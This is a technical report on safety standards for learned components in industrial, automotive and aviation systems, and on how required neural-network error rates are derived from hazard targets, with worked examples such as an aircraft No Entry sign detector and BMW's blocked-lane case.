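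| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can decide automatically | The network that shuts off the fuel |
| A2 | Part of the system, but does not decide | A network that looks for signs of wear in a valve |
| B1 and B2 | Used only in development, with and without automated decisions in the resulting function | A tool that helps engineers tune a shutdown function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often a shutdown is needed |
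| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network that plans staff rotas on a separate computer |

Developers can use class I technology in any role by following existing standards. Class II needs additional requirements at every level from A1 to C. The scheme offers no requirements for class III except at level D, where separation keeps the AI from interfering with the safety function and existing standards are enough to show that the separation works.

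Level C is easy to overlook, but a learned controller can tighten the requirements on a safety function it is not part of. In the earlier example, a process went out of control once every 10 years, and its shutdown function could have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of up to 5×10⁻⁴. If a learned controller let the process go out of control once every 5 years, the limit would halve to 2.5×10⁻⁴.

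The scheme also allows learning during operation only at level D. At every other level, training has to finish before the system enters service. If a network keeps changing, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested, and this reason applies to all the standards in this field. More data doesn't necessarily make the network safer, because one that sees mostly ordinary conditions can get better at those and worse at rare, dangerous ones.

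### What a class II developer has to show

TR 5469 divides the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, find methods that support them, and set criteria for accepting the results. For the flame detector, part of the plan might be:

| Stage | Desired property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
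|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | The films cover every kind of fire expected in the room | Compare them with the plant's hazard analysis | No kind of fire missing |
| Learning | The network recognises fires it was not trained on | Test it on new fires | No misses in 460 independent tests |
| Producing outputs | A blocked camera does not go unnoticed | Cover the lens on purpose | A warning within 5 seconds |

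The steps come from ISO and the IEC, but the entries here are invented. If the test fires were realistic, 460 tests without a failure would let the team claim, at 99% confidence, that the network's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at most 10⁻². Whether 10⁻² is good enough is a separate question. The developer has to argue that all the criteria together satisfy a general principle of acceptable risk, such as making the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

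Developers should consider properties such as how much the system does without human control, how well people can understand its decisions, how complicated its surroundings are, and whether an attacker could manipulate its inputs. These properties can conflict; for example, a network that is easier to explain may perform worse. Adding a human supervisor can also create a new risk, as when a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious.

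ISO and the IEC call it "a relatively novel approach" to apply statistics to a learned component's surroundings, as engineers do to random hardware failures and to software proven in use. The calculation is the same as for conventional software, such as Sizewell B's, but a team has to know much more about the inputs. A reactor protection system reads a limited set of measurements, while the possible images from even a fixed camera are far harder to describe.

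Ladkin's main objection is that the report describes too narrow a kind of AI system. In the passage Ladkin quotes, a model contains knowledge and an algorithm uses it, for example to make a prediction. An adaptive flight controller, by contrast, sends commands that move the aircraft, and sensor measurements of the new motion become its next inputs. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with such a controller, partly to test whether a pilot could keep normal control after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces.

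Some of this objection may no longer apply, because the text that India adopted is worded differently. In that version, the model itself computes the output, and the algorithm sets the model's parameters during training. ISO and the IEC also acknowledge that their diagram leaves out feedback loops in which an AI system changes the situation it responds to, but they do not say how to assess such a loop. Under their table, a controller that keeps learning in flight could be used only where it had no effect on safety, which would defeat the purpose of the F-15 experiment.

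### The third edition of IEC 61508

In February 2025 the IEC circulated a draft of Part 1 that brings these classes into the main standard as "software technology classes". Under the draft, the standard applies to class I software as it does to any other software, and to class II software only together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not extend the standard to class III software, though the IEC notes that the concept of a safety integrity level can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class.

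This last point could mislead buyers. Suppose the flame detector's hardware has a PFD of 5×10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band, and its network misses 2% of fires. The function fails on about 2% of demands, so it performs in the SIL 1 band. A supplier could still truthfully advertise the computer as suitable for SIL 3, but that claim would not cover the network. The IEC also states that applying the standard to one part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL.

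The draft keeps the rule that a developer who meets every requirement may treat the function's target as achieved. This rule is a problem for class II software. If the target were SIL 2, a team could follow every prescribed method and still have a network that misses 2% of realistic test fires, twice the SIL 2 limit. Some of those misses may remain whatever the team does. The measurement should then outweigh the record of compliance, since the definition of safety integrity covers failures from every cause. TS 22440 could resolve this by requiring the measured error rate to fit within the SIL target.

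The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, but the IEC had not published Part 1 by mid-November. The 61508 Association, which helps to prepare Britain's contribution to the standard, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published standard.

The new edition seems to keep the classes, since the IEC's summary of it clarifies the scope for "artificial intelligence", with "software technology class" in brackets. The summary does not repeat the conditions for each class, and these may have changed because national committees could comment on them after February 2025. The IEC's draft scope for Part 3, which covers software, listed classes II and III alongside class I, without repeating the condition that class II needs TS 22440. Read literally, that scope would bring class III software into the standard, which contradicts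 Part 1.

None of the main changes that the IEC lists for Part 3 mentions AI, but some could affect it. New requirements for development tools might apply to the software that trains a network. There are also new requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. This is a particular concern with networks because retraining can introduce new errors.

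### The stage of TS 22440

TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 will contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 worked examples. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, says Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Developers are supposed to use TS 22440 alongside a functional safety standard.

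ISO/IEC TS 22440 was still unfinished in mid-2026. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. At the end of June, Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* still taught from a draft and warned that its content might change.

The draft of IEC 61508 makes class II software depend on TS 22440, so the order of publication matters. If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will cover a company's flame-detecting network only on a condition that the company cannot yet meet. The company could work from the drafts, but it would have to persuade its assessor that they are good enough and might have to repeat some of the work later.

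### ISO 21448 for cars

ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, the hazards that remain when nothing has broken. It applies to both learned and hand-written software, although TR 5469 notes that one of ISO 21448's annexes discusses machine learning.

Developers look for triggering conditions, which are features of a situation that could make the car behave dangerously. Low sun behind a pedestrian is an example. They then divide driving scenarios into four groups:

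| | The car is safe | The car may cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Known scenario** | Confirm with tests | Improve the car, or restrict where the function works |
| **Unknown scenario** | No action possible | Search for it with varied simulations and road driving |

The aim is to shrink both groups in the right-hand column until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's operators had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks on that route, so the scenario was known. ISO 21448 would have required the company to show that its car could handle such people, or to keep the car away from places where they were likely to cross. ISO published the first edition four years after the crash.

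ISO 21448 has no equivalent of ASIL A to D. Developers do not have to analyze a hazard further if it could not injure anyone or if people could easily avoid the harm. Every other hazard goes through the same process, and there is no table requiring extra methods for the worst ones.

The developers also set an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more injuries per mile than human drivers do, and a validation target, the amount of evidence that would show the car meets the criterion. They have to justify both. Showing that few dangerous scenarios remain undiscovered is harder. Nobody can list undiscovered scenarios, so the evidence has to be statistical, and for fatal crashes it may take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to collect.

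A company can reduce that burden by restricting when and where the function operates. If its cars drive only on motorways in daylight, there are fewer scenarios to search, and tests in those conditions provide stronger evidence. The developers then have to show that the car can recognise when it is leaving those conditions. ISO 21448 permits such a restriction for any function, but using a learned component does not make it mandatory.

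### ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in cars

ISO published PAS 8800 in December 2024 to cover AI in road vehicles more specifically. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is an interim document that ISO must replace or withdraw within six years. PAS 8800 sets out how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and how safety work on the AI fits into safety work on the whole vehicle. Roughly, ISO 26262 continues to cover hardware faults and ordinary coding mistakes, ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies in the vehicle's functions, and PAS 8800 covers AI errors that contribute to hazards from either source.

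Suppose a car must brake for pedestrians on unlit city streets. The developers turn this into a requirement for the AI system, such as the share of pedestrians it must detect at 40 metres. They then derive data requirements, including how many night images they need and how accurate the labels must be. They choose a type of network, analyse how it might go wrong, test it, and plan how to monitor it once customers are driving the car. An assurance argument links this evidence to the claim that the AI system is safe enough.

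This fills several of the gaps that researchers found in ISO 26262, because PAS 8800 treats data and generalisation as central.

PAS 8800 still leaves developers with two large decisions. Its methods are the same for a network that could cause an ASIL D hazard as for one that could cause an ASIL A hazard, so developers have to decide how much further to go at the higher level. PAS 8800 also assumes that the targets already exist. It explains what to do with a maximum rate of missed pedestrians, for example, but developers have to obtain that rate from somewhere else.

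The lack of grading matters less than it may seem, because there is little evidence that the stricter software methods in ISO 26262 lead to fewer failures. A similar table for networks would have even less experience behind it, but it would give suppliers a common minimum and make it harder for a company in a hurry to do too little for its most dangerous functions.

The lack of a target is more serious. A team can test its network on a million images and find that it misses 0.3% of pedestrians, but without a target the team cannot tell whether that is low enough to release the car. Two companies could follow PAS 8800 equally carefully and accept miss rates that differ by a factor of ten.

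### The safety case in UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without a human supervising them. UL published the first edition in 2020 and the third in 2023. It is built around a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. A developer might claim that a car will not hit pedestrians at night, divide that claim into claims about detection, prediction and braking, and support the claim about detection with test results.

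The other standards also use such arguments. For example, the IEC suggests a safety case as one way to show conformance with the new IEC 61508. But in UL 4600, the safety case is the main thing developers must produce, and the standard consists largely of prompts about what it should address. For machine learning, these prompts cover the training and test data, how robust the network is to variation in its inputs, and whether changes after release could make the product less safe.

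UL 4600 grades its prompts from mandatory to recommended, and developers can omit some if they explain why. The grades rank topics in the safety case, not hazards, so they do not work like SILs. The standard sets no maximum accident rate, no minimum test mileage and no limit on the use of machine learning.

This freedom suits a technology that changes quickly, since nobody has to follow a list of methods that was out of date before the standard appeared. The drawback is that everything depends on the quality of the argument. A persuasive safety case can still rest on a bad assumption, and its writers usually want the product to go ahead, so UL requires an independent assessment. The assessors check whether the safety case is complete and well supported, but have no numerical threshold to compare it with.

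UL also requires companies to keep checking their claims after release, using what it calls safety performance indicators. If the safety case assumes that the car misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000 at night, the company needs a way to measure the miss rate on the road. A rate of one in 200 would show that the assumption was wrong, even if nobody had been hurt. This is one of the more useful ideas in these documents, because operating domains change and the original tests cannot reveal later changes. It works only if the car can detect its own misses, perhaps by comparing the camera with lidar.

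### ED-324/ARP6983 for aviation

Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, are writing a joint standard for learned components in aviation, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. The responsible EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

The group's task includes certifying AI systems that, "unlike other avionics software", have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Non-determinism describes training better than the finished product. The larger problem with the finished product is that engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights.

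The draft adds a machine learning process between the aircraft system's requirements and the usual software and hardware processes. Engineers write requirements for the learned part, including the operating domain it must handle. They then collect matching data, train a model and verify it. Programmers implement the verified model under DO-178C. To meet a requirement to recognise runway signs in rain, for example, engineers would train the model on images of signs in rain and test it on other such images, rather than write a line of code for that requirement.

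Rigour still depends on the development assurance level, so a component whose failure could be catastrophic must meet more objectives than one whose failure would have a minor effect. As with DO-178C, meeting the objectives does not imply a failure rate. But a learned model has a measurable error rate, and safety engineers will want the developer, who is responsible for doing so, to show how it relates to the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic failures.

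The first version of ED-324 will not cover every kind of learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report for June 2027 on the gaps the standard leaves for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Supporting information and a report on use cases are due at the same time, so the first companies to apply the standard may have no official examples for six months.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

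An industry standard becomes a normal route to certification only when regulators accept it. The European regulator EASA has published its own guidance in the meantime, most recently in a concept paper of March 2024. It divides AI systems by how much they leave to people:

| EASA level | Role | Example | In the 2024 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | Highlights other aircraft on a display | Yes |
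| 2 | Works in a team with a person | Carries out agreed tasks while the pilot watches | Yes |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement | Lands the aircraft without a pilot | No |

The guidance therefore sets clearer limits than the car standards do on where developers can use learning. It covers only models that stop learning before approval. The number of objectives depends on both the AI level and the assurance level.

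EASA's alternative to conventional software assurance, which it calls "learning assurance", covers the data, the training process and the performance of the finished model. Under it, EASA asks developers to quantify how well the model will perform on unseen inputs. DO-178C does not require such a figure, and EASA does not specify what the figure must be.

A network's error rate is easier to estimate than to compare with aviation's limits, which are set per flight hour. If a network made no errors on 10,000 independent, realistic images, its error rate would be at most about 4.6×10⁻⁴ per image at 99% confidence. To compare that figure with an hourly limit, an applicant has to justify estimates of how many images matter in an hour, how often several in a row are wrong, and how often a wrong output would endanger the aircraft.

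The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA took the first step towards formal rules by opening a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. Like the 2024 guidance, it covers levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal to apply this framework to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. A manufacturer that wants approval before those rules take effect has to agree with the regulator on what evidence is enough for each project.

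## How a required error rate is derived for a learned component

Aviation safety limits apply per flight hour, but the error rate of a neural network that processes camera images is measured per image. Pai works through the conversion for a system that warns pilots about No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. A camera films the scene ahead, a neural network looks for the sign in each image, and a controller alerts the crew if the network finds one. Pai took the system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) and corrected part of its fault tree.

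### From the hazard to a missed sign

A crew that overlooks a No Entry sign could taxi the wrong way along a one-way taxiway or onto a road. Pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs, so the alert is only a second layer of protection. Pai therefore keeps the earlier study's "minor" rating for a faulty alert, which allows 10⁻³ malfunctions per flight hour.

The fault tree divides this allowance among the possible causes. The alert can malfunction because hardware fails, the cockpit warning system behaves incorrectly, or the learned component misses a sign or reports one that isn't there. Pai follows aviation practice in leaving ordinary software mistakes out of the tree, but departs from it by assigning the network's errors a probability and including them alongside the hardware failures. He justifies this with the input-based account of failure, since the images that the network gets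 wrong occur with some frequency.

| Step | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Alert malfunctions per flight hour | 10⁻³ |
| The same over an average flight of 4 hours | 4×10⁻³ |
| Share for missed signs, per flight | 4×10⁻⁴ |
| Per sign, with two signs in an average flight | 2×10⁻⁴ |

Pai states the last figure per taxi operation and assumes one sign in each.

The severity rating is easier to dispute than the arithmetic. The TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics in Munich assigns level C, the level for major failures, to the version of its related sign reader that can make emergency stops, even though the pilot can override it. *Runway Sign Classifier* rates failures as minor only if the system does no more than inform pilots, and suggests level A or B for a version that helps to steer an aircraft by itself. Pai's system can also brake automatically, but he leaves that function out of the analysis,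 so his target does not cover it.

### From a missed sign to a single image

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the network must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, in which the network examines 12 images. The component reports a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12, in any order, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.

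Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and assume that the images are independent. The binomial formula then gives

probability of missing the sign = sum over k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images fail. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7×10⁻⁵, and the whole sum is 5.0×10⁻⁵. With p = 0.124, the sum just reaches the target of 2×10⁻⁴. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin. The network may therefore miss the sign in one image out of 10, although the component may miss only one sign in 5,000.

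Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution, a rougher approximation. They required 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image. The binomial formula gives 4×10⁻⁴ for those values, which is twice the target.

Pai also limits the share of misses in each set of 12 images to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. The limit makes sense for a typical approach to a sign, but three misses exceed it, and a network with an acceptable miss rate of 10% would produce three or more in 11% of sets.

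The calculation is surprisingly forgiving if the hazard is more severe. Keeping the same fault tree shares and changing only the severity gives:

| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Missed signs allowed | Highest miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 2×10⁻⁴ | 12.4% |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁶ | 6.2% |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁸ | 3.1% |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 2×10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6% |

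A safety target a million times stricter requires the network's miss probability per image to be only eight times lower. An assessor should be suspicious of such a small change. It comes from multiplying at least seven miss probabilities together, which is valid only if misses on different images are statistically independent.

### Why failure probability equals generalisation error

Machine learning engineers score each answer with a loss, which is a penalty for being wrong. The generalisation error is the average loss over all the inputs the network will meet, weighted by the probability of each input. Under zero-one loss, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the generalisation error is the combined probability of all the inputs on which the network fails, which is by definition its failure probability.

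Pai proves this equality in a few lines, and it allows a safety engineer to put a figure from machine learning into a fault tree. The equality depends on the choice of loss. Engineers usually train a classifier with a loss that also depends on its confidence, so an average loss of 0.1 does not mean that one answer in 10 is wrong.

In the aircraft example, the inputs are images that contain a No Entry sign, so the generalisation error is the miss rate per image. Pai requires it to be at most 0.124.

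### How many test images

Testers have to estimate the generalisation error from a sample, and a lucky sample could make the network look better than it is. Pai therefore sets a stricter limit of 0.1 for the miss rate in tests. The largest error he allows in the estimate is 0.012, half the 0.024 gap between the two limits.

A result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the sample size. For n independent samples and a tolerance ε,

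chance that the estimate is off by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting this chance to 1 in 1,000 gives

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400

The sample size depends far more on the tolerance than on the confidence level, because halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples needed. *SAVER* (2024) tested a network that steers a light aircraft along a runway. With a tolerance of 0.1 and the same 1 in 1,000 chance, it needed 381 samples.

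Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of inputs. Pai suggests using the normal approximation instead, which would reduce the number of images required to about 6,800 for a miss rate near 10%.

Either way, the samples must be representative and independent, so 12 images from one approach to a sign count for much less than 12 independent samples. If testers take one image from each approach, and an average flight includes approaches to two signs, collecting 26,400 images would require 13,200 flights.

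### When misses come in groups

The binomial calculation also treats the 12 images as independent, although they show one sign, in one kind of weather, over 1.2 seconds.

Learned detectors on cars can miss the same object repeatedly. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give the example of a distant car that a laser-based detector missed for three scans in a row. Software that treated misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, would have lowered its estimated probability that the car was there from 99.9% to 11%, while software that modeled misses as persistent would still have put it at 87.5%. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes a typical case in which the network fails to detect a pedestrian at long range and first does so 2.5 seconds before a possible collision.

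The next table shows four networks that all miss the sign in 10% of images, so all of them meet Pai's limit per image:

| Pattern of misses | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the 2×10⁻⁴ target |
|---|---|---|
| Every image is independent | 5×10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| The network never sees 1 sign in 1,000; other misses are independent | 1×10⁻³ | 5 times |
| Half of all misses lead to another miss in the next image | 1.1×10⁻² | 54 times |
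| All 12 images succeed or fail together | 10⁻¹ | 500 times |

The third pattern is not extreme, because the average run of misses lasts only two images, or about a fifth of a second. *PEM* (2023) also models each detection outcome as dependent on the previous one, and fits the probabilities to driving data. An engineer who assumed the third pattern would have to limit the miss rate to about 0.35% per image, compared with 12.4% under the independent model.

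*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports driving simulations in which the length of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car with a poor detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, made the same binomial assumption for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software forgets a vehicle after 9 missed scans in a row, and another 5 without braking could cause a crash, so they counted any approach with at least 14 misses in up to 55 scans as dangerous. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 uncrowded scenes and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. After adding a margin for sampling error, they used 6.7% and 11%:

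| Scenes | Miss rate used | Probability of at least 14 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded | 6.7% | 1.2×10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 11% | 2.1×10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes made up about 4% of the total but contributed nearly 90% of the calculated risk, mostly because the team had so few of them to test. The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes than in the others. The final bound was 2.2×10⁻⁷ crashes per scan. At ten scans a second, this is about one crash in 125 hours of driving, under the cautious assumptions that there is a stopped car at every junction and that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash.

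Salay and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. They suggest separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. They also distinguish errors by cause, since those due to rain may be independent from one scan to the next, while those due to a car's reflective surface will recur.

### Pai's reply

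Pai agrees that the images are not independent. He replies that the binomial model only specifies what the network must achieve, and that testers must not use the model to verify the network's performance. They have to test the component on realistic, correlated sequences of images.

He also argues that random behaviour is a "tolerable worst-case". It lies between a network that always gives the right answer and one that always gives the wrong answer, so requirements based on it are the minimum, and any network that satisfies them will meet the safety target.

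The distinction between specifying and verifying is sound. The 2×10⁻⁴ limit is one of Pai's requirements, so a network that fails on correlated images should fail the test of that requirement. But the worst-case argument does not work for the miss rate per image. Independent misses lie between two extremes, so they are not the worst case. Among networks with a 10% miss rate, those whose misses come in groups can be up to 2,000 times worse than one whose misses are independent. A developer could meet Pai's per-image limit exactly and still deliver a component that misses one sign in 10.

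The limit per image is still useful as an early target for the people who train the network, but the evidence for safety has to come from whole approaches. This takes no more approaches than the sample size calculation, which needed one image from each of 26,400 independent approaches. Testers instead record all 12 images from each. If the component reports every sign, they can claim with 99.5% confidence that it misses fewer than 2×10⁻⁴ of signs, without assuming anything about how images within an approach are related. As with any test that allows no failures, a good component can easily fail. One that missed 5×10⁻⁵ of signs would have only a 27% chance of passing.

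Engineers can also allow for correlation in the specification. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) sets aside a share of the risk for situations in which a robot's vision cannot make safe detections, and assumes a cautious detection rate everywhere else. For the aircraft, engineers could allot half of the target to signs that the network never detects, at most 1 in 10,000, and half to independent misses. The limit per image would fall only from 12.4% to about 11%. The limit on signs that are never detected would be harder to demonstrate, but developers would know to look for the signs that matter most.

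### Estimating the error rate from the inputs up

Pai starts from a hazard and derives the error rate a network must achieve. Dong and colleagues assess the error rate a trained network actually achieves, measured as the probability that it misclassifies the next random input.

They divide the possible inputs into small cells. In each cell, they estimate how often real inputs will fall there and what share of inputs the network gets wrong, and then add up the products:

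error rate = sum over all cells of (frequency of the cell × share of the cell misclassified)

The cells must be small enough that everything in one cell has the same correct label. To find a suitable size, the team measures the shortest distance between two examples with different labels.

In a simple demonstration, a network sorts points on a square into two classes. The team used 62,500 cells:

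| Measure | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 1.8% |
| Average over all cells, counted equally | 0.30% |
| Average weighted by how often inputs occur | 0.49% |

Weighting raised the average because the network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. An unweighted average would have made the network look better than it would be in use.

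The weighted figure is still little more than a quarter of the ordinary test error, and one of the method's assumptions may help explain why. Many cells contain no labelled examples, so the team treats the network's most common answer in such a cell as correct. If the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts it as right. Dong and colleagues recognise this and suggest asking people to label more examples. This weakness would be serious for a sign detector, because a type of sign that the network never detects would cause 12 misses in a row.

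Photographs have far too many possible values to divide into cells directly, so the team used a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers. They estimated the frequencies from those numbers and tested only a random sample of cells. This adds further assumptions, including that the collected images represent real use. Developers often collect similar numbers of each type of object so that the network learns them all, and such data would first need reweighting to match real use.

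The method can reveal trade-offs that do not show up in a single test score. The team found that training a network to resist small changes to its images, which usually makes the network more reliable, can make the whole system less reliable. When they trained a wheeled robot's sign detector this way, its average precision on ordinary images fell from 0.98 to about 0.81.

The two approaches answer different questions, so a project needs both. Dong and colleagues also use fault trees to work down from hazards, but for an underwater inspection robot they had no acceptable hazard rate to start from. They wanted to require the robot to perform at least as well as human divers, but found there might not be enough data on how often divers make mistakes.

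### When the operating domain shifts

Both methods depend on how often each kind of input occurs. If that changes after the test, the miss rate per image can stay almost the same while the probability of missing a sign rises sharply. Suppose the network misses the sign in 5% of images in clear weather and 30% in heavy rain, and that misses are independent within each kind of weather:

| | Dry airport | Rainy airport |
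|---|---|---|
| Share of approaches in heavy rain | 0.4% | 4% |
| Average miss rate per image | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Probability of missing a sign | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | 1.5×10⁻³ |

The component is well within Pai's limit of 10% per image at both airports, but at the rainy one it misses nearly eight times as many signs as the target allows. In heavy rain it misses 3.9% of all signs, and approaches in heavy rain account for nearly all of the risk. An airline that monitored only the average miss rate would see it rise by less than one percentage point.

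To recalculate the risk for a new airport, the airline needs to know how often each kind of weather occurs there. Salay and colleagues suggest taking frequencies like these from public sources, such as weather bureaus for rain and sales figures for car colours. Conditions other than weather also matter. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (2025) found that the best settings for a tracking model differed considerably from one street video to another, and that the chance of detecting a person depended on how much of them was visible.

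Pai wants the rest of the system to ensure that the network receives only the kinds of image it was designed for. He treats unusual images as part of the operating domain, so they would count towards the failure probability. Dong and colleagues propose estimating the input frequencies continuously while the system is in use, with a separate check for sudden changes. This would detect a wetter season without anyone labelling new images, but labelled examples would still be needed to measure how well the network handles something new, such as a redesigned sign.

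### What false alarms add

Pai's calculation covers only approaches where a sign is present. The fault tree has a single allowance for the learned component's missed signs and false alarms combined, and he assigns all of it to missed signs. He acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic and plans to extend the model.

Requiring fewer detections makes missed signs rarer but false alarms more common. Suppose the network also sees a sign in 5% of images that contain none, independently each time:

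| Detections required out of 12 | Highest miss rate that meets the 2×10⁻⁴ target | Probability of a false alarm in 12 images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 1.8×10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 12% | 1.1×10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 8% | 5×10⁻⁷ |

There are also many more opportunities for a false alarm than for a missed sign. An aircraft meets about two No Entry signs per flight, but 10 minutes of taxiing contain about 500 separate sets of 12 images. If the alert requires 6 detections in a set, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 0.6% per flight, which exceeds the 0.4% allowed for all malfunctions of the alert. If it requires 7, the probability falls to about 0.02%, but the network then needs a lower miss rate per image.

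Testers therefore need to count alarms as well as images the component gets wrong. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) does this for a device that follows a person from the air. The device starts to follow only after three consistent detections in a row and a check that the target moves like a person, so its developers ran the complete system on 10-second clips with nobody in them.

False detections persist too. Motro and Ghosh describe a case where their detector reported a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together as a vehicle. Each detection had only a 15% chance of being real. In their simplified calculation, treating four such detections as independent would give a 99.8% probability that a vehicle was there. Changing their tracking software to allow for persistent false detections raised its accuracy score from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weaker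 one. Allowing for persistent misses raised the scores by only 0.2 and 1.3.

Another airfield sign that resembles No Entry could fool the network in all 12 images, in which case requiring 7 detections instead of 6 would make no difference. Pai's analysis assumes there are no such signs. An airline would have to check that assumption at every airport it uses, because one misleading sign beside a busy taxiway could set off an alert each time an aircraft passed.

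## Whether safe systems can be built from unreliable learned parts

An aircraft system that alerts pilots to No Entry signs can tolerate an occasional miss because the pilots are also looking for the signs. When no person is watching, other parts of the system have to make up for the learned component's errors. The National Academies describe the challenge for safety engineers as designing systems with a lower failure rate than their learned components can achieve alone.

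Engineers have three main arrangements for doing this, and often combine them:

| Arrangement | How it works | What carries the integrity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Several different learned channels examine the same scene, and the system acts if enough of them agree | The channels together, their independence and the voter |
| Checker | A simple conventional program blocks dangerous outputs from the learned component | The checker |
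| Fallback | The system moves to a safe state when it detects a problem | The detector and whatever produces the safe state |

### A simple checker

In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) assign the function's full SIL or ASIL to the checker. Developers can then treat the learned component as having no safety role, provided that no shared cause can disable both the component and the checker and that a failure in one cannot spread to the other. They do not need to know the learned component's error rate. If the checker is simple enough that it may be perfect, Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel formula also applies to the pair.

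*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 car, gives an example from less automated cars. If a lane-keeping system turned the wheel violently, the driver could not control the car even with both hands on the wheel, so the hazard is ASIL D. A limiter can cap the steering force without camera data. Gentle steering errors remain possible, but the driver can correct them. One lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours might therefore be acceptable, and road tests can demonstrate that rate.

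A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver may look away until the car alerts them to take over. While the driver is looking away, even a gentle drift out of the lane is dangerous, and the limiter cannot prevent it because it has no information about where the lane is. A checker with this information would need its own sensors, and probably its own network. Checkers therefore work best when engineers can define a dangerous output without interpreting the scene.

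### BMW's blocked-lane example

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 car drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The framework, written by people from BMW, exida and two other organisations, uses simplified examples, particularly simplified numbers. The figures illustrate the method and are not the car's real safety data.

In one hazard, the vehicle ahead steers around another that has stopped partly in the lane. The BMW will hit the stopped vehicle unless it reacts. The framework works backwards from an acceptable death rate:

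| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Blocked lanes | 1 in 50 hours, or 2×10⁻² per hour |
| Chance of a collision if the car does not react | 1 |
| Chance that the collision kills someone | 0.1 |
| Death rate if the car never reacts | 2×10⁻³ per hour |
| Death rate allowed for this hazard | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| **Largest acceptable probability of not reacting** | **10⁻⁹ ÷ (2×10⁻³) = 5×10⁻⁷** |

The allowed death rate is a tenth of the human drivers' rate in the example, since other hazards need a share of the total.

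Under ISO 26262, the same hazard is rated S3 for severity, E2 for exposure and C3 for controllability. These add up to 8, which gives only ASIL B. Yet if a lane is blocked once every 50 hours, allowing a 5×10⁻⁷ probability of failing to react each time means allowing one failure per 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is the same as the standard's limit on random hardware failures for ASIL D.

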